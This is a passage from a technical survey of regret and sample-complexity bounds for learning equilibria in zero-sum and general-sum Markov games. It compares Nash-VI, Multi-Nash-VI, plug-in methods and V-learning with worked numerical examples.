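The maximiser picks the row and the minimiser picks the column. Each player assumes the best about the untried bottom-right entry, so the maximiser counts it as 1 and the minimiser counts it as 0. In every CCE of these two matrices, the players choose that entry with probability at least ½, so they soon learn its payoff.

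### Why a coarse correlated equilibrium is enough

Nash-VI solves for a CCE where VI-ULCB solves for a Nash equilibrium, an idea Liu and colleagues credit to Xie and colleagues (2020). This turns a PPAD-hard problem into a linear program. Once learning is complete, nothing is lost. The upper and lower matrices then agree, and with $Q$ for their common value, $v$ for the value of this zero-sum matrix game, and $\mu$ and $\nu$ for the marginals of $\pi$, the two CCE conditions give

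$$v\ \le\ \max_{a'}\mathbb E_{b\sim\nu}Q(a',b)\ \le\ \mathbb E_\pi Q\ \le\ \min_{b'}\mathbb E_{a\sim\mu}Q(a,b')\ \le\ v.$$

The outer inequalities hold because a best-responding maximiser gets at least $v$ against any strategy of the minimiser, and no strategy of the maximiser guarantees more than $v$. All five quantities are therefore equal, so $(\mu,\nu)$ is a Nash equilibrium.

During learning the matrices differ, and a CCE of the pair need not be close to a Nash equilibrium of anything. The regret proof gets by with two weaker facts. One is that $\overline V_h(s)$ is at least what the maximiser would get, according to $\overline Q_h$, from any single action against the minimiser's marginal strategy. If $\overline Q_h$ lies above the value of a best response, so does $\overline V_h$, and the same argument works for the lower values. The other is that

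$$\overline V_h(s)-\underline V_h(s)=\mathbb E_\pi\big[\overline Q_h-\underline Q_h\big],$$

so the uncertainty at a state is the average uncertainty of the joint actions the players are about to choose there. A Nash equilibrium has both properties too, but the proof never uses the independence that makes it hard to compute.

The players do have to draw their actions jointly while they learn. If they randomised independently, they would choose joint actions with different frequencies, and the equation would no longer describe the data they collect. The regret bound still covers both kinds of play. The players' gains from deviating from the correlated policy $\pi$ add up to

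$$\big(V_1^{\dagger,\nu}-V_1^{\pi}\big)+\big(V_1^{\pi}-V_1^{\mu,\dagger}\big)=V_1^{\dagger,\nu}-V_1^{\mu,\dagger},$$

and $V_1^\pi$ cancels. The total is the same as if the players had used the marginals of $\pi$ independently. This cancellation is special to zero-sum games.

### Removing √S with the auxiliary bonus

The bonuses must be large enough to make $\overline Q_h$ an upper bound. Suppose that $\overline V_{h+1}$ already lies above the best-response value $V_{h+1}^{\dagger,\nu}$. Then $\overline Q_h$ lies above $Q_h^{\dagger,\nu}$ as long as $\beta+\gamma$ covers the error from using estimated transitions,

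$$\big|(\widehat P_h-P_h)V_{h+1}^{\dagger,\nu}\big|.$$

If $V_{h+1}^{\dagger,\nu}$ were a fixed function, Hoeffding's inequality would bound this error by about $H/\sqrt N$, since the average of $N$ independent samples from a range of length $H$ is rarely off by more. But the function depends on $\nu$, which the algorithm computed from the same data as $\widehat P_h$, so the errors in the two may be related.

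Bai and Jin deal with this by bounding the error for all functions from the $S$ states to $[0,H]$ at once. Approximating these functions to accuracy $\eta$ takes about $(H/\eta)^S$ representative functions, and applying Hoeffding's inequality to each one multiplies the logarithm inside the square root by $S$. The bonus becomes $H\sqrt{S/N}$, and the extra $\sqrt S$ also appears in the regret bound.

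Liu and colleagues instead use the equilibrium value $V^\star$. It is unknown, but it is a property of the game and does not depend on the data. They split the error into two parts:

$$(\widehat P_h-P_h)V_{h+1}^{\dagger,\nu}=(\widehat P_h-P_h)V_{h+1}^{\star}+(\widehat P_h-P_h)\big(V_{h+1}^{\dagger,\nu}-V_{h+1}^{\star}\big).$$

Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the part with $V^\star$ alone and bounds it by about $H/\sqrt N$. The remaining part contains the difference $V^{\dagger,\nu}_{h+1}-V^\star_{h+1}$, which still depends on the data but is small. Both functions lie between $\underline V_{h+1}$ and $\overline V_{h+1}$, so they differ by at most $\overline V_{h+1}-\underline V_{h+1}$.

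To use this, the proof bounds the error in each next-state probability separately. Up to constants and logarithms, the error for next state $s'$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\widehat P_h(s')}{N}}+\frac1N\ \le\ \frac{\widehat P_h(s')}{H}+\frac{2H}{N},$$

because the geometric mean of $\widehat P_h(s')/H$ and $H/N$ is no larger than their sum. Multiplying by the difference in values and adding over the $S$ next states gives at most

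$$\frac1H\,\widehat P_h\big(\overline V_{h+1}-\underline V_{h+1}\big)+\frac{2H^2S}{N}.$$

The first term is the auxiliary bonus $\gamma$, up to the constant $c$. The second becomes part of $\beta$. The number of states now appears in a term that shrinks as $1/N$, whereas in the VI-ULCB bonus it appears in a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. In the running example, after 100,000 visits the VI-ULCB bonus is 0.1, while $H/\sqrt N$ and $H^2S/N$ are about 0.03 and 0.01.

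### Why the auxiliary bonus does not blow up

The auxiliary bonus feeds uncertainty about later steps back into earlier ones, on top of the uncertainty they inherit anyway. The factor $1/H$ keeps this harmless. Write $\Delta_h$ for $\overline V_h-\underline V_h$ at the state the players reach at step $h$. Subtracting the lower value from the upper one, and replacing estimated with true transitions by the same argument as before, gives

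$$\Delta_h\ \le\ \Big(1+\frac{c'}{H}\Big)\Delta_{h+1}+O\Big(\frac{H}{\sqrt N}+\frac{H^2S}{N}\Big)+\text{noise},$$

with a new constant $c'$. The noise has mean zero and comes from the random draws of actions and next states. Over a whole episode, an error grows by at most $(1+c'/H)^H\le e^{c'}$, a constant that does not depend on $H$. With $c'=1$ and ten steps, that is a factor of 2.6. If the auxiliary bonus were equal to the full expected gap at the next step, errors would at least double at every step and grow more than a thousandfold.

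It remains to add up the bonuses over all the episodes. If the players visit a table entry $n$ times, its terms $1/\sqrt N$ add up to at most $1+1/\sqrt2+\dots+1/\sqrt n\le2\sqrt n$. There are $HSAB$ entries, one for each combination of step, state and joint action, and they share $T=KH$ visits. The total is largest if the visits are spread evenly, which gives at most $2\sqrt{HSAB\,T}$. Multiplying by $H$ gives a regret of order

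$$\sqrt{H^3SAB\,T}=\sqrt{H^4SAB\,K}.$$

The noise adds only about $\sqrt{H^3K}$. The product $AB$ enters here because the algorithm estimates the transitions of every joint action separately, and each entry adds to the bound.

### Removing √H with variances

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the next state's value varies over the whole range from 0 to $H$ at every step. Bernstein's inequality uses the actual variance $\sigma^2$ of that value, which replaces $H/\sqrt N$ with $\sigma/\sqrt N$ plus a term of order $H/N$.

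The variances cannot be large at every step, because the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and $H$ and so has a variance of at most $H^2$. By the law of total variance, the expected variances of the individual transitions therefore sum to at most $H^2$, which is 100 in the running example. Assuming the worst case at every step would give $H^3$, or 1,000.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bonuses over all episodes add up to at most

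$$\sum\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N}\ \le\ \sqrt{\sum\sigma^2}\,\sqrt{\sum\frac1N}\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{H^2K}\,\sqrt{HSAB}=\sqrt{H^3SAB\,K}.$$

The algorithm needs the variance of an unknown value, so it estimates that variance using the midpoint of $\overline V_{h+1}$ and $\underline V_{h+1}$ and the estimated transitions. Liu and colleagues show that the resulting error is again at most a $1/H$ fraction of the next-step gap plus a term of order $1/N$, so it fits into the same recursion.

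With this bonus, Theorem 4 of Liu and colleagues bounds the regret, with probability at least $1-p$, by a constant times

$$\sqrt{H^2SAB\,T\,\iota}+H^3S^2AB\,\iota^2,\qquad \iota=\log(SABT/p).$$

The table compares the leading terms in episodes, without constants and logarithms.

| | Leading term | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| VI-ULCB | $\sqrt{H^4S^2AB\,K}$ | $5{,}000\sqrt K$ |
| Nash-VI, Hoeffding bonus | $\sqrt{H^4SAB\,K}$ | $1{,}581\sqrt K$ |
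| Nash-VI, Bernstein bonus | $\sqrt{H^3SAB\,K}$ | $500\sqrt K$ |
| Lower bound | $\sqrt{H^3S(A+B)\,K}$ | $316\sqrt K$ |

### The initial phase

For short runs, the leading term alone understates Nash-VI's regret bound. The theorem's second term, $H^3S^2AB$, comes from the part of the bonus that shrinks as $1/N$, and it depends on $K$ only through logarithms. In the running example, this term is 2.5 million, and the leading term exceeds it only after $H^3S^3AB$, or 25 million, episodes.

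The VI-ULCB bound is smaller than the Nash-VI bound until about 309,000 episodes, though by then neither is much below the trivial bound of $HK$. After a million episodes, the bounds are 5 million for VI-ULCB and 3 million for Nash-VI.

The sample complexity has the same problem. Nash-VI needs order

$$\frac{H^3SAB}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{H^3S^2AB}{\varepsilon}$$

episodes, and the first term is the larger one only if $\varepsilon<1/S$. For the usual target of $\varepsilon=1$, the first term is 250,000 and the second is 2.5 million. That is still nine times better than the 25 million of VI-ULCB, but not a hundred times better, as the leading terms would suggest.

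Logarithmic factors make the initial phase much longer. The second term contains $\iota^2$ and the leading term only $\sqrt\iota$, so the number of episodes at which they become equal is multiplied by $\iota^3$, or about 27,000 when $\iota$ is around 30.

Nobody has shown that such an initial phase is necessary. For a single agent, *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* proved optimal regret for every number of episodes, with no initial phase. No such result seems to exist yet for zero-sum Markov games, but the single-agent result makes it likely that the extra term comes from the current algorithm and its proof.

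The main attempt to match Nash-VI with a different kind of algorithm made the initial phase far longer. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2023) studies a model-free method, which updates values directly without estimating transition probabilities. Such methods normally waste data because they rely on roughly the latest $1/H$ of the samples, since older samples reflect outdated estimates of the next state's value.

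Feng and colleagues avoid most of this waste with variance reduction. They write the next-state value as a reference value, which rarely changes, plus a correction. The algorithm can use all the samples to estimate the reference value, and the correction is small enough to estimate from recent samples alone. For a single agent, the latest upper value makes a good reference because upper values only go down. In games they can go up again when the CCE changes, so the algorithm uses as its reference the pair of upper and lower values that has been closest together so far.

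This gives a sample complexity of $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ for small ε, the same as Nash-VI. But the algorithm fixes the reference value of a state only after order $H^7SAB$ visits to it, which is 2.5 billion in the running example. The proof also has an error term of $S^2(AB)^{3/2}H^8T^{1/4}$, whose average per episode would fall to 1 only after about $3\times10^{16}$ episodes. The result also doesn't bound equilibrium regret. The upper and lower values are only guaranteed to enclose the equilibrium value, so the guarantee covers a mixture of past policies that the algorithm outputs at the end, not the policies it played during learning.

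### AB or A + B?

The regret bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of at most $\sqrt{\min(A,B)}$. The gap is small in the running example (500 against 316), but with 100 actions per player the ratio is about 7.

The difference disappears in turn-based games such as Go, because the number of joint actions at a step is then at most $\max(A,B)$. Bai and Jin use this to replace $AB$ with $A+B$ in the VI-ULCB bound, and the number of table entries in the Nash-VI proof shrinks in the same way. The leading term of the Nash-VI bound then matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithms. It remains open how much simultaneous moves increase the regret.

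Recent work has settled the question for games with one state and one step. Bai and Jin had already proved a bound that depends on $A+B$ for such games, but only for the sum of the two players' external regrets, which they call weak regret and which can be far below the equilibrium regret. For equilibrium regret, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play under Adaptivity Constraints* (2024) gives a bound of $\sqrt{ABK}$, with an algorithm that updates its policies in only about $\log\log K$ batches.

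Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, removed the product. With $d$ actions per player, the strategies played in round $t$ have a gap of at most order $\sqrt{d/t}$, up to logarithms, in all rounds at once with high probability. Adding these gaps over $K$ rounds gives an equilibrium regret of order

$$\sum_{t=1}^{K}\sqrt{\frac dt}\ \le\ 2\sqrt{dK},$$

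which matches the lower bound. With 100 actions per player, the leading factor falls from 100 to 10, before constants.

Zhang's algorithm estimates only $d$ losses per player instead of the full $d\times d$ payoff matrix. Each player has an auxiliary strategy that shifts probability toward actions with low estimated losses. The players play averages of their past auxiliary strategies and a baseline pair from the previous phase. Averaging keeps play stable while the auxiliary strategies change, and each phase halves the guaranteed gap.

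*Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and Wang, 2026) provides further evidence from individual games. It analyses an algorithm that samples a payoff matrix from its posterior distribution and plays a Nash equilibrium of that matrix. If the true game has a unique equilibrium, the expected regret grows as a constant times $\sqrt K$, and the constant depends only on the equilibrium strategies and the noise. When each player mixes evenly over $d$ actions, the constant is of order $\sqrt{d\log d}$, regardless of how many other actions there are. The other actions add only a term of order $\log K$, but the size of that term depends on the game, so the result gives no worst-case bound.

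None of this extends easily to games with several steps. In a one-step game, a player can form an unbiased estimate of what each action would have earned by dividing the chosen action's payoff by the probability of choosing it. Over several steps, an action's payoff includes the value of the next state, which depends on what both players do later, and their policies change as they learn. Bai and Jin identified this as the obstacle in 2020, and it remains one for equilibrium regret.

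The bounds for Markov games that come closest each give something up:

- Sample complexity can already scale with $A+B$. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, proved this with extra factors of $H$, but their algorithm has no $\sqrt K$ regret guarantee.
- *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses random draws from the learner's beliefs in place of bonuses. Its regret bound is $HS\sqrt{ABHK}$ up to logarithms, which still has $AB$ and is a factor of $\sqrt S$ above the leading term of Nash-VI.
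- Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, bounds the gap after $t$ steps by $(A+B)\,t^{-1/4}$ times factors for the other features of the game. The setting is a game without episodes in which players can reach every state quickly whatever they do. Summed over time, the bound grows as the ¾ power of the number of steps. Since $A+B$ is outside the square root and always at least $2\sqrt{AB}$, it does not improve on $\sqrt{AB}$ even in its dependence on the actions.

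The most recent result, from November 2026, bounds a different regret. In *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) consider a learner who faces an arbitrary opponent and never sees the opponent's actions. Their bound has the right growth in $K$ and depends on the number of actions of only one player. They count the states of all steps together, so with $S$ states per step the bound becomes $H^{5/2}S\sqrt{AK}$. The algorithm that attains it does not run in polynomial time.

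The benchmark is the equilibrium value of the game, or a stricter version that accounts for the policies the opponent used. If both players ran this algorithm, the bound implies that their average payoffs would approach the equilibrium value. Their policies could still be easy to exploit. In the matching-pennies cycle, for example, both players earn exactly the equilibrium value on average, but the equilibrium regret is as large as possible.

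## What is lost when the game is general-sum?

When the players' rewards are unrelated, the best regret bound is a factor of $\sqrt{HS}$ larger than Nash-VI's. It is the bound of Liu and colleagues from the first section,

$$\sqrt{H^4S^2\Big(\prod_i A_i\Big)K},$$

which holds for any number of players and for NE, CE and CCE alike. With two players this is the rate of VI-ULCB, so general-sum theory is still where zero-sum theory stood before Nash-VI.

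No known lower bound shows that the gap is unavoidable for CE or CCE. The extra $\sqrt S$ factor seems to come from a feature of general-sum games that the zero-sum proof cannot handle, but existing tools look sufficient to remove the extra $\sqrt H$ factor.

### Multi-Nash-VI

The algorithm behind the bound is Multiplayer Optimistic Nash Value Iteration (Multi-Nash-VI). Like Nash-VI, it works backward through the estimated game before each episode. In a zero-sum game one pair of estimates serves both players, because the minimiser's optimistic estimate is also the maximiser's pessimistic one. With unrelated rewards, each player $i$ needs its own pair:

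$$\overline Q_{i,h}=\min\{r_{i,h}+\widehat P_h\overline V_{i,h+1}+\beta,\ H\},\qquad \underline Q_{i,h}=\max\{r_{i,h}+\widehat P_h\underline V_{i,h+1}-\beta,\ 0\}.$$

The bonus $\beta$ is of order $H\sqrt{S/N}$, where $N$ is again the number of times the players have tried the joint action. There is no auxiliary bonus, and $\beta$ does not depend on variances.

At every state, the algorithm solves the one-step game in which each player's payoffs are its own upper estimates. The solution must be the same type of equilibrium the algorithm is meant to find, whereas Nash-VI could solve for a CCE at each state and still end up with an NE. The lower estimates do not affect play and serve only to certify the result, since the current policy's equilibrium gap is at most the largest difference $\overline V_{i,1}(s_1)-\underline V_{i,1}(s_1)$ over the players.

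For the five-player version of the running example, this means filling in ten tables of 312,500 entries each before every episode, then solving 100 one-step games with 3,125 joint actions each.

### Where the second √S enters

The proof has to show that each upper value exceeds what the player could earn from a best response. Suppose this holds at step $h+1$. Unless the cap at $H$ applies, the definitions give

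$$\overline Q_{i,h}-Q_{i,h}^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}=\widehat P_h\big(\overline V_{i,h+1}-V_{i,h+1}^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}\big)+(\widehat P_h-P_h)V_{i,h+1}^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}+\beta.$$

The first term on the right is nonnegative, so $\beta$ only has to cover the second, which is the error from using estimated transitions. The best-response value again depends on the data, so Liu and colleagues return to Bai and Jin's argument for VI-ULCB. That argument bounds the error for all possible next-step value functions at once, which introduces the $\sqrt S$ in the bonus.

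This crude argument holds for every player's value simultaneously, so the bonus does not grow with the number of players. It also holds for the value of the best strategy modification, even though a player with five actions has $5^5=3{,}125$ possible modifications at each state and step. The theorem therefore gives the same bound for CE regret as for CCE regret, although a CE must be stable against more deviations.

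Added up over all visits as for Nash-VI, the bonuses come to at most

$$H\sqrt S\times 2\sqrt{HS\Big(\prod_i A_i\Big)KH}\;=\;2\sqrt{H^4S^2\Big(\prod_i A_i\Big)K}.$$

One factor of $\sqrt S$ comes from having $S$ states to learn about and also appears in the lower bound. The other comes from the bonus.

### Is the problem that there are many equilibria?

Liu and colleagues say that the auxiliary bonus and the Bernstein technique do not apply to general-sum games, but do not explain why. Their zero-sum proof splits the best-response value into the equilibrium value $V^\star$, which does not depend on the data, and a correction small enough for the auxiliary bonus to cover.

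An obvious explanation is that a general-sum game has no single equilibrium value to use as $V^\star$. The coordination game in the first section, for example, has Nash equilibria worth 1, ½ and ⅓ to the first player. But this can't be the whole story, because having only one equilibrium is not enough. In the following game, each entry gives the first player's payoff and then the second's:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
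|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 0.99, 0.99 | 0, 1 |
| First defects | 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 |

Defecting always gives a player 0.01 more than cooperating, so the only equilibrium of any of the three kinds is for both players to defect, and each then receives 0.01. But if both cooperate, neither can gain more than 0.01 by deviating. A learner whose estimates are off by a few hundredths may therefore have both players cooperate for a long time.

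Suppose this game describes the values at the next step, and the first player's lower and upper values are 0.97 and 1. The player's best-response value of 1 is in this interval, but the equilibrium value of 0.01 is far below it. Splitting off the equilibrium value would leave a correction of 0.99, which an auxiliary bonus based on an interval of width 0.03 could not cover.

Nothing like this can happen in a zero-sum game. The maximiser's best-response value is at least $V^\star$ whatever the minimiser does, and the minimiser can always hold the maximiser to $V^\star$ or less. Any policy with a gap of 0.01 therefore has a value within 0.01 of $V^\star$.

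The equilibrium does not have to be unique either. If all players receive the same reward, the learner can treat them as a single agent that chooses joint actions. A policy's equilibrium gap is then at most its shortfall from the best joint policy, so an optimal single-agent algorithm avoids both losses and has equilibrium regret of order $\sqrt{H^3S(\prod_iA_i)K}$. Yet such games can have many equilibria of different value. For example, if two players each earn 1 when both choose A, ½ when both choose B and nothing otherwise, then both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B.

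The zero-sum proof requires a fixed value to which the learner's estimates converge. Zero-sum games and games with a common reward have such a value, but general-sum games may not.

### The same loss when exploring without rewards

We can check this explanation against Multi-VI-Zero, the reward-free algorithm of Liu and colleagues for any number of players. It explores by choosing the joint actions with the most uncertain consequences, and keeps the estimated transitions from the episode with the smallest overall uncertainty. Once the rewards are available, it solves the estimated game.

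Multi-VI-Zero needs order $H^4S^2\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, compared with $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$ for the two-player zero-sum version when $\varepsilon$ is small. Here the general-sum bound is larger only by a factor of $S$. The dependence on $H$ is the same because, without rewards, the zero-sum algorithm could not use variances either.

The exploration bonus in the zero-sum version is again smaller by a factor of $\sqrt S$, and the proof also relies on $V^\star$. This time it uses a property of zero-sum matrix games: the value never changes by more than the largest change in any payoff, so if the estimated game is close to the true one, their equilibrium values are close too.

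General-sum games have no such stability. If a lone cooperator's payoff in the game above rises from 0 to 0.02 and a lone defector's falls from 1 to 0.98, cooperating becomes better whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to cooperate. Each player's equilibrium value rises from 0.01 to 0.99, although no payoff has changed by more than 0.02.

The learner can still find an approximate equilibrium. Theorem 16 of Liu and colleagues guarantees that every NE, CE or CCE of the estimated game is an ε-approximate equilibrium of the same kind in the true game. If the estimated game is the altered one, the players will cooperate, and cooperation has a gap of only 0.01 in the true game. The learner has then found a good approximate equilibrium without learning the value of the exact one. The proof uses the bound over all functions because it has to compare the values of data-dependent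 policies directly.

### The √H looks recoverable

Nash-VI saves a factor of $\sqrt H$ by applying Bernstein's inequality to $V^\star$, so this argument is also unavailable in general-sum games. But a cruder variance-dependent inequality holds for all functions at once.

The errors in the estimated probabilities of the $S$ next states add up to zero, so subtracting a constant from $V$ doesn't change $(\widehat P_h-P_h)V$. Take the constant to be the average $\widehat P_hV$. Bounding the error in each probability separately, as in the Nash-VI proof, gives

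$$\big|(\widehat P_h-P_h)V\big|\ \lesssim\ \sum_{s'}\bigg(\sqrt{\frac{\widehat P_h(s')}{N}}+\frac1N\bigg)\big|V(s')-\widehat P_hV\big|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{S\,\widehat\sigma^2}{N}}+\frac{HS}{N},$$

where $\widehat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the next state's value under the estimated probabilities, and the last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Because this holds for every $V$, it does not matter whether $V$ depends on the data.

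The rest of the Nash-VI argument then seems to go through:

- The algorithm does not know the best-response value, but that value lies between the player's lower and upper estimates. As in Nash-VI, it can compute the variance from their midpoint, and the auxiliary bonus returns to cover the resulting error.
- Regret counts the player with the largest gap in each episode. The algorithm can tell before the episode which player has the largest difference between its upper and lower values, and the variances of that player's value still sum to at most $H^2$ on average.

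The bonuses therefore add up to order

$$\sqrt S\,\sqrt{H^2K}\,\sqrt{HS\prod_iA_i}\;=\;\sqrt{H^3S^2\Big(\prod_iA_i\Big)K},$$

plus an initial term of order $H^3S^2\prod_iA_i$. This is only a sketch of a proof, but it suggests that the extra $\sqrt H$ comes from the choice of bonus and not from general-sum games themselves. In the two-player running example, it would lower the leading term from $5{,}000\sqrt K$ to about $1{,}581\sqrt K$.

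How regret or sample complexity must depend on the horizon would still be an open question. Chen and colleagues write that the optimal power of $H$ for learning equilibria online is unknown and may differ from the single-agent one. A bound can have the right power of $H$ and still be far from optimal because it grows with the number of joint actions.

### How a simulator removes the √S

With a generative model, general-sum games do not suffer either loss. Chen and colleagues describe a simple plug-in method. The learner draws $N$ next states for every combination of step, state and joint action, uses the observed frequencies as transition probabilities, and computes an equilibrium of the resulting game. For any $\varepsilon\le\sqrt H$, order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples per combination are enough for a gap of at most ε, up to logarithms. The total is

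$$\frac{H^4S\prod_iA_i}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{transitions},\qquad\text{or the equivalent of}\qquad\frac{H^3S\prod_iA_i}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{episodes}.$$

With two players in the running example, that is 1,000 samples for each of 2,500 combinations, or as many transitions as in 250,000 episodes. Multi-Nash-VI needs 25 million episodes for the same accuracy. With five players, the figures are 31 million and 3.1 billion episodes. In both cases, Multi-Nash-VI needs $HS=100$ times as many.

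The plug-in method has no fixed equilibrium value to rely on either, so it uses independence instead. If the planner works backward from the last step, the policies and values it computes for steps $h+1$ to $H$ depend only on samples from those steps, which are independent of the samples from step $h$. The next-step value function is random, but it can therefore be treated as fixed when analyzing the samples from step $h$. Bernstein's inequality then applies directly, without a covering argument over all value functions.

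This also explains the number of samples. At each step the error is about $\sigma/\sqrt N$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the next state's value. The variances over an episode sum to at most about $H^2$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the errors sum to at most

$$\sqrt{H}\,\sqrt{\frac{H^2}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{H^3}{N}},$$

which equals ε when $N=H^3/\varepsilon^2$.

Online play breaks the independence, because the next states that the players happen to reach at step $h$ determine where they collect data at step $h+1$. If a joint action has led to state $s'$ more often than its true probability would suggest, the learner overestimates the probability of $s'$. The extra visits also shrink the learner's bonuses at $s'$, which tends to lower its upper value for that state. The error in the estimated probabilities is therefore correlated with the values they multiply. The effect on policies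 can be greater, since a small change in the upper values may switch the one-step solution to a completely different equilibrium.

That sensitivity also makes it hard to use a standard remedy, the leave-one-out argument, which Chen and colleagues count among the main tools for sharp bounds. Such an argument replaces the samples for one table entry with something fixed, so that the recomputed value function is independent of those samples, and then shows that the value function has hardly changed. In the game with cooperators and defectors, however, changing payoffs by 0.02 moved the equilibrium value by 0.98. A leave-one-out proof for general-sum games would need some way to keep the planner from switching between equilibria.

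### The gap in the running example

The table shows the factor multiplying $\sqrt K$ in each regret bound, omitting constants and logarithms. The second row comes from the bound sketched above, and the third shows what regret would be if online play could match the plug-in method.

| | Leading term | 2 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Nash-VI | $\sqrt{H^4S^2\prod_iA_i\,K}$ | 5,000 | 55,900 |
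| With variances (sketch) | $\sqrt{H^3S^2\prod_iA_i\,K}$ | 1,581 | 17,700 |
| Matching the plug-in method (not proved) | $\sqrt{H^3S\prod_iA_i\,K}$ | 500 | 5,590 |
| Lower bound | $\sqrt{H^3S\max_iA_i\,K}$ | 224 | 224 |

The ratio of Multi-Nash-VI's regret bound to the lower bound is the square root of the ratio given earlier for episodes. For two players it is about 22. The horizon and the number of states each contribute a factor of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$, and the second player's actions contribute a factor of $\sqrt5\approx2.2$. For five players the ratio is 250, and the joint actions contribute a factor of 25.

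### Has anyone improved the bound?

There seems to be no regret bound in the literature from 2022 to 2026 for ordinary general-sum games that is linear in $S$ under the root or has the optimal power of $H$. Some later work extends the method to new problems. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025), for example, adapts Nash value iteration to players who each weigh several objectives and do not know their rewards in advance. It assumes a subroutine that finds exact Nash equilibria of one-step games, and bounds each policy's gap by the expected sum of the bonuses along its path.

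The most promising candidate comes from robust games, in which a player judges a policy by its worst-case value over all transition probabilities within a distance σ of the true ones. Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, compute upper and lower values for each player much as Multi-Nash-VI does, but with worst-case expectations, and bound the robust versions of NE, CE and CCE regret. Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, list the resulting bound as

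$$\sqrt{\min\{1/\sigma,\,H\}\;HS\Big(\prod_iA_i\Big)T},$$

where σ is the smallest distance any player allows for. This is linear in $S$ under the root.

As σ approaches zero, the robust game turns into an ordinary one and the minimum becomes $H$. Gai and Shi define $T$ as the number of episodes, but the formula would then be $\sqrt{H^2S(\prod_iA_i)K}$. This cannot hold for ordinary games, because with only one active player it is smaller than the single-agent lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt H$. If $T$ counts steps, the formula becomes $\sqrt{H^3S(\prod_iA_i)K}$, the third row of the table.

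A bound of that size for ordinary games would remove the entire $\sqrt{HS}$ loss. It would also be surprising, because the next-step values in a robust game depend on the data just as much as in an ordinary one. Until someone proves such a bound, it is better to treat the robust bound as a reason to investigate further.

Farhat and colleagues construct a robust game in which the worst-case transitions lead to states that the players never see while learning, and every algorithm's regret grows linearly in $K$. Any $\sqrt K$ bound has to exclude such games. They also show that, even without this problem, robust regret must be at least of order $\sqrt{(\prod_iA_i)K}$ in the worst case. No known lower bound for CE or CCE regret in ordinary games grows with the number of joint actions.

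## Can the bound avoid counting joint actions?

For CE and CCE it can, at least when the bound is on the number of episodes needed to learn an equilibrium. V-learning, the algorithm that Jin and colleagues published in 2021, finds an ε-approximate CCE in order

$$\frac{H^5\,S\,\max_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, and the number of players enters only through a logarithm. Song and colleagues independently proved the same bound for small ε. In the running example it comes to 5 million episodes with two players and still 5 million with five, compared with 25 million and 3.1 billion for Multi-Nash-VI. The guarantee is for a policy assembled after training, so it does not bound the equilibrium regret of the policies the players use while they learn.

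The bound for Multi-Nash-VI grows with the number of joint actions because the algorithm estimates the transitions for each one. In V-learning, each player learns only how well its own actions do, on average, against whatever the others are playing. This is enough for a CCE, because a player who deviates from one faces only the others' average behaviour.

### One player's view

For every state and step, a player keeps a visit count, a probability distribution over its own actions, and an upper estimate $V_h(s)$ of its value. The estimates start at $H+1-h$, the most it could still earn. On the $t$-th visit to state $s$ at step $h$, the player draws an action, receives a reward $r$, sees the next state $s'$, and updates

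$$\widetilde V_h(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,\widetilde V_h(s)+\alpha_t\big(r+V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\big),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t},$$

where $\beta_t$ is a bonus. Capping the result at $H+1-h$ gives the new $V_h(s)$. The player doesn't need to see anyone else's actions. In the five-player example it stores 100 values, whereas a table with an entry for each joint action would need 312,500.

After $t$ visits, $\widetilde V_h(s)$ is a weighted average of what the player recorded on those visits, and visit $i$ has weight

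$$\alpha_t^i=\alpha_i\prod_{j=i+1}^{t}(1-\alpha_j).$$

The weights favour recent visits because the early ones relied on values for step $h+1$ that the player had barely begun to learn. With $H=10$ and 100 visits, the last ten carry about two-thirds of the weight and the first fifty less than a thousandth.

With a plain average, $\alpha_t=1/t$, an error on one of the first visits would enter every later estimate, with a total weight of about $\ln K$, and passing through all $H$ steps could multiply it by $(\ln K)^H$. With the step size above, the weights of any single visit in all later estimates add up to $1+1/H$, so errors grow by a factor of at most $(1+1/H)^H<e$ over an episode. Q-learning uses the same step size for the same reason.

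### Choosing actions with a bandit algorithm

One number per state does not tell a player which action to take. V-learning leaves this choice to an adversarial bandit algorithm, a procedure for choosing repeatedly among $A$ actions when the learner sees only the loss of the action it chose, and the losses may change arbitrarily between rounds. Each player runs a separate copy at every state and step, and after each visit passes that copy the loss

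$$\frac{H-r-V_{h+1}(s')}{H}.$$

The algorithm has to cope with changing losses because the other players keep changing their policies and the player's own estimates $V_{h+1}$ keep moving.

Let $\theta_i$ be the distribution the player used on visit $i$, and $\ell_i(a)$ the expected loss of action $a$ on that visit. The bandit algorithm must keep the weighted regret small:

$$\max_a\ \sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_t^i\Big(\mathbb E_{a'\sim\theta_i}\ell_i(a')-\ell_i(a)\Big)\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\frac{HA}{t}}.$$

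The weights are the same as those in the value estimate, so that the proof can compare $V_h(s)$ directly with what a single action would have earned over the same visits.

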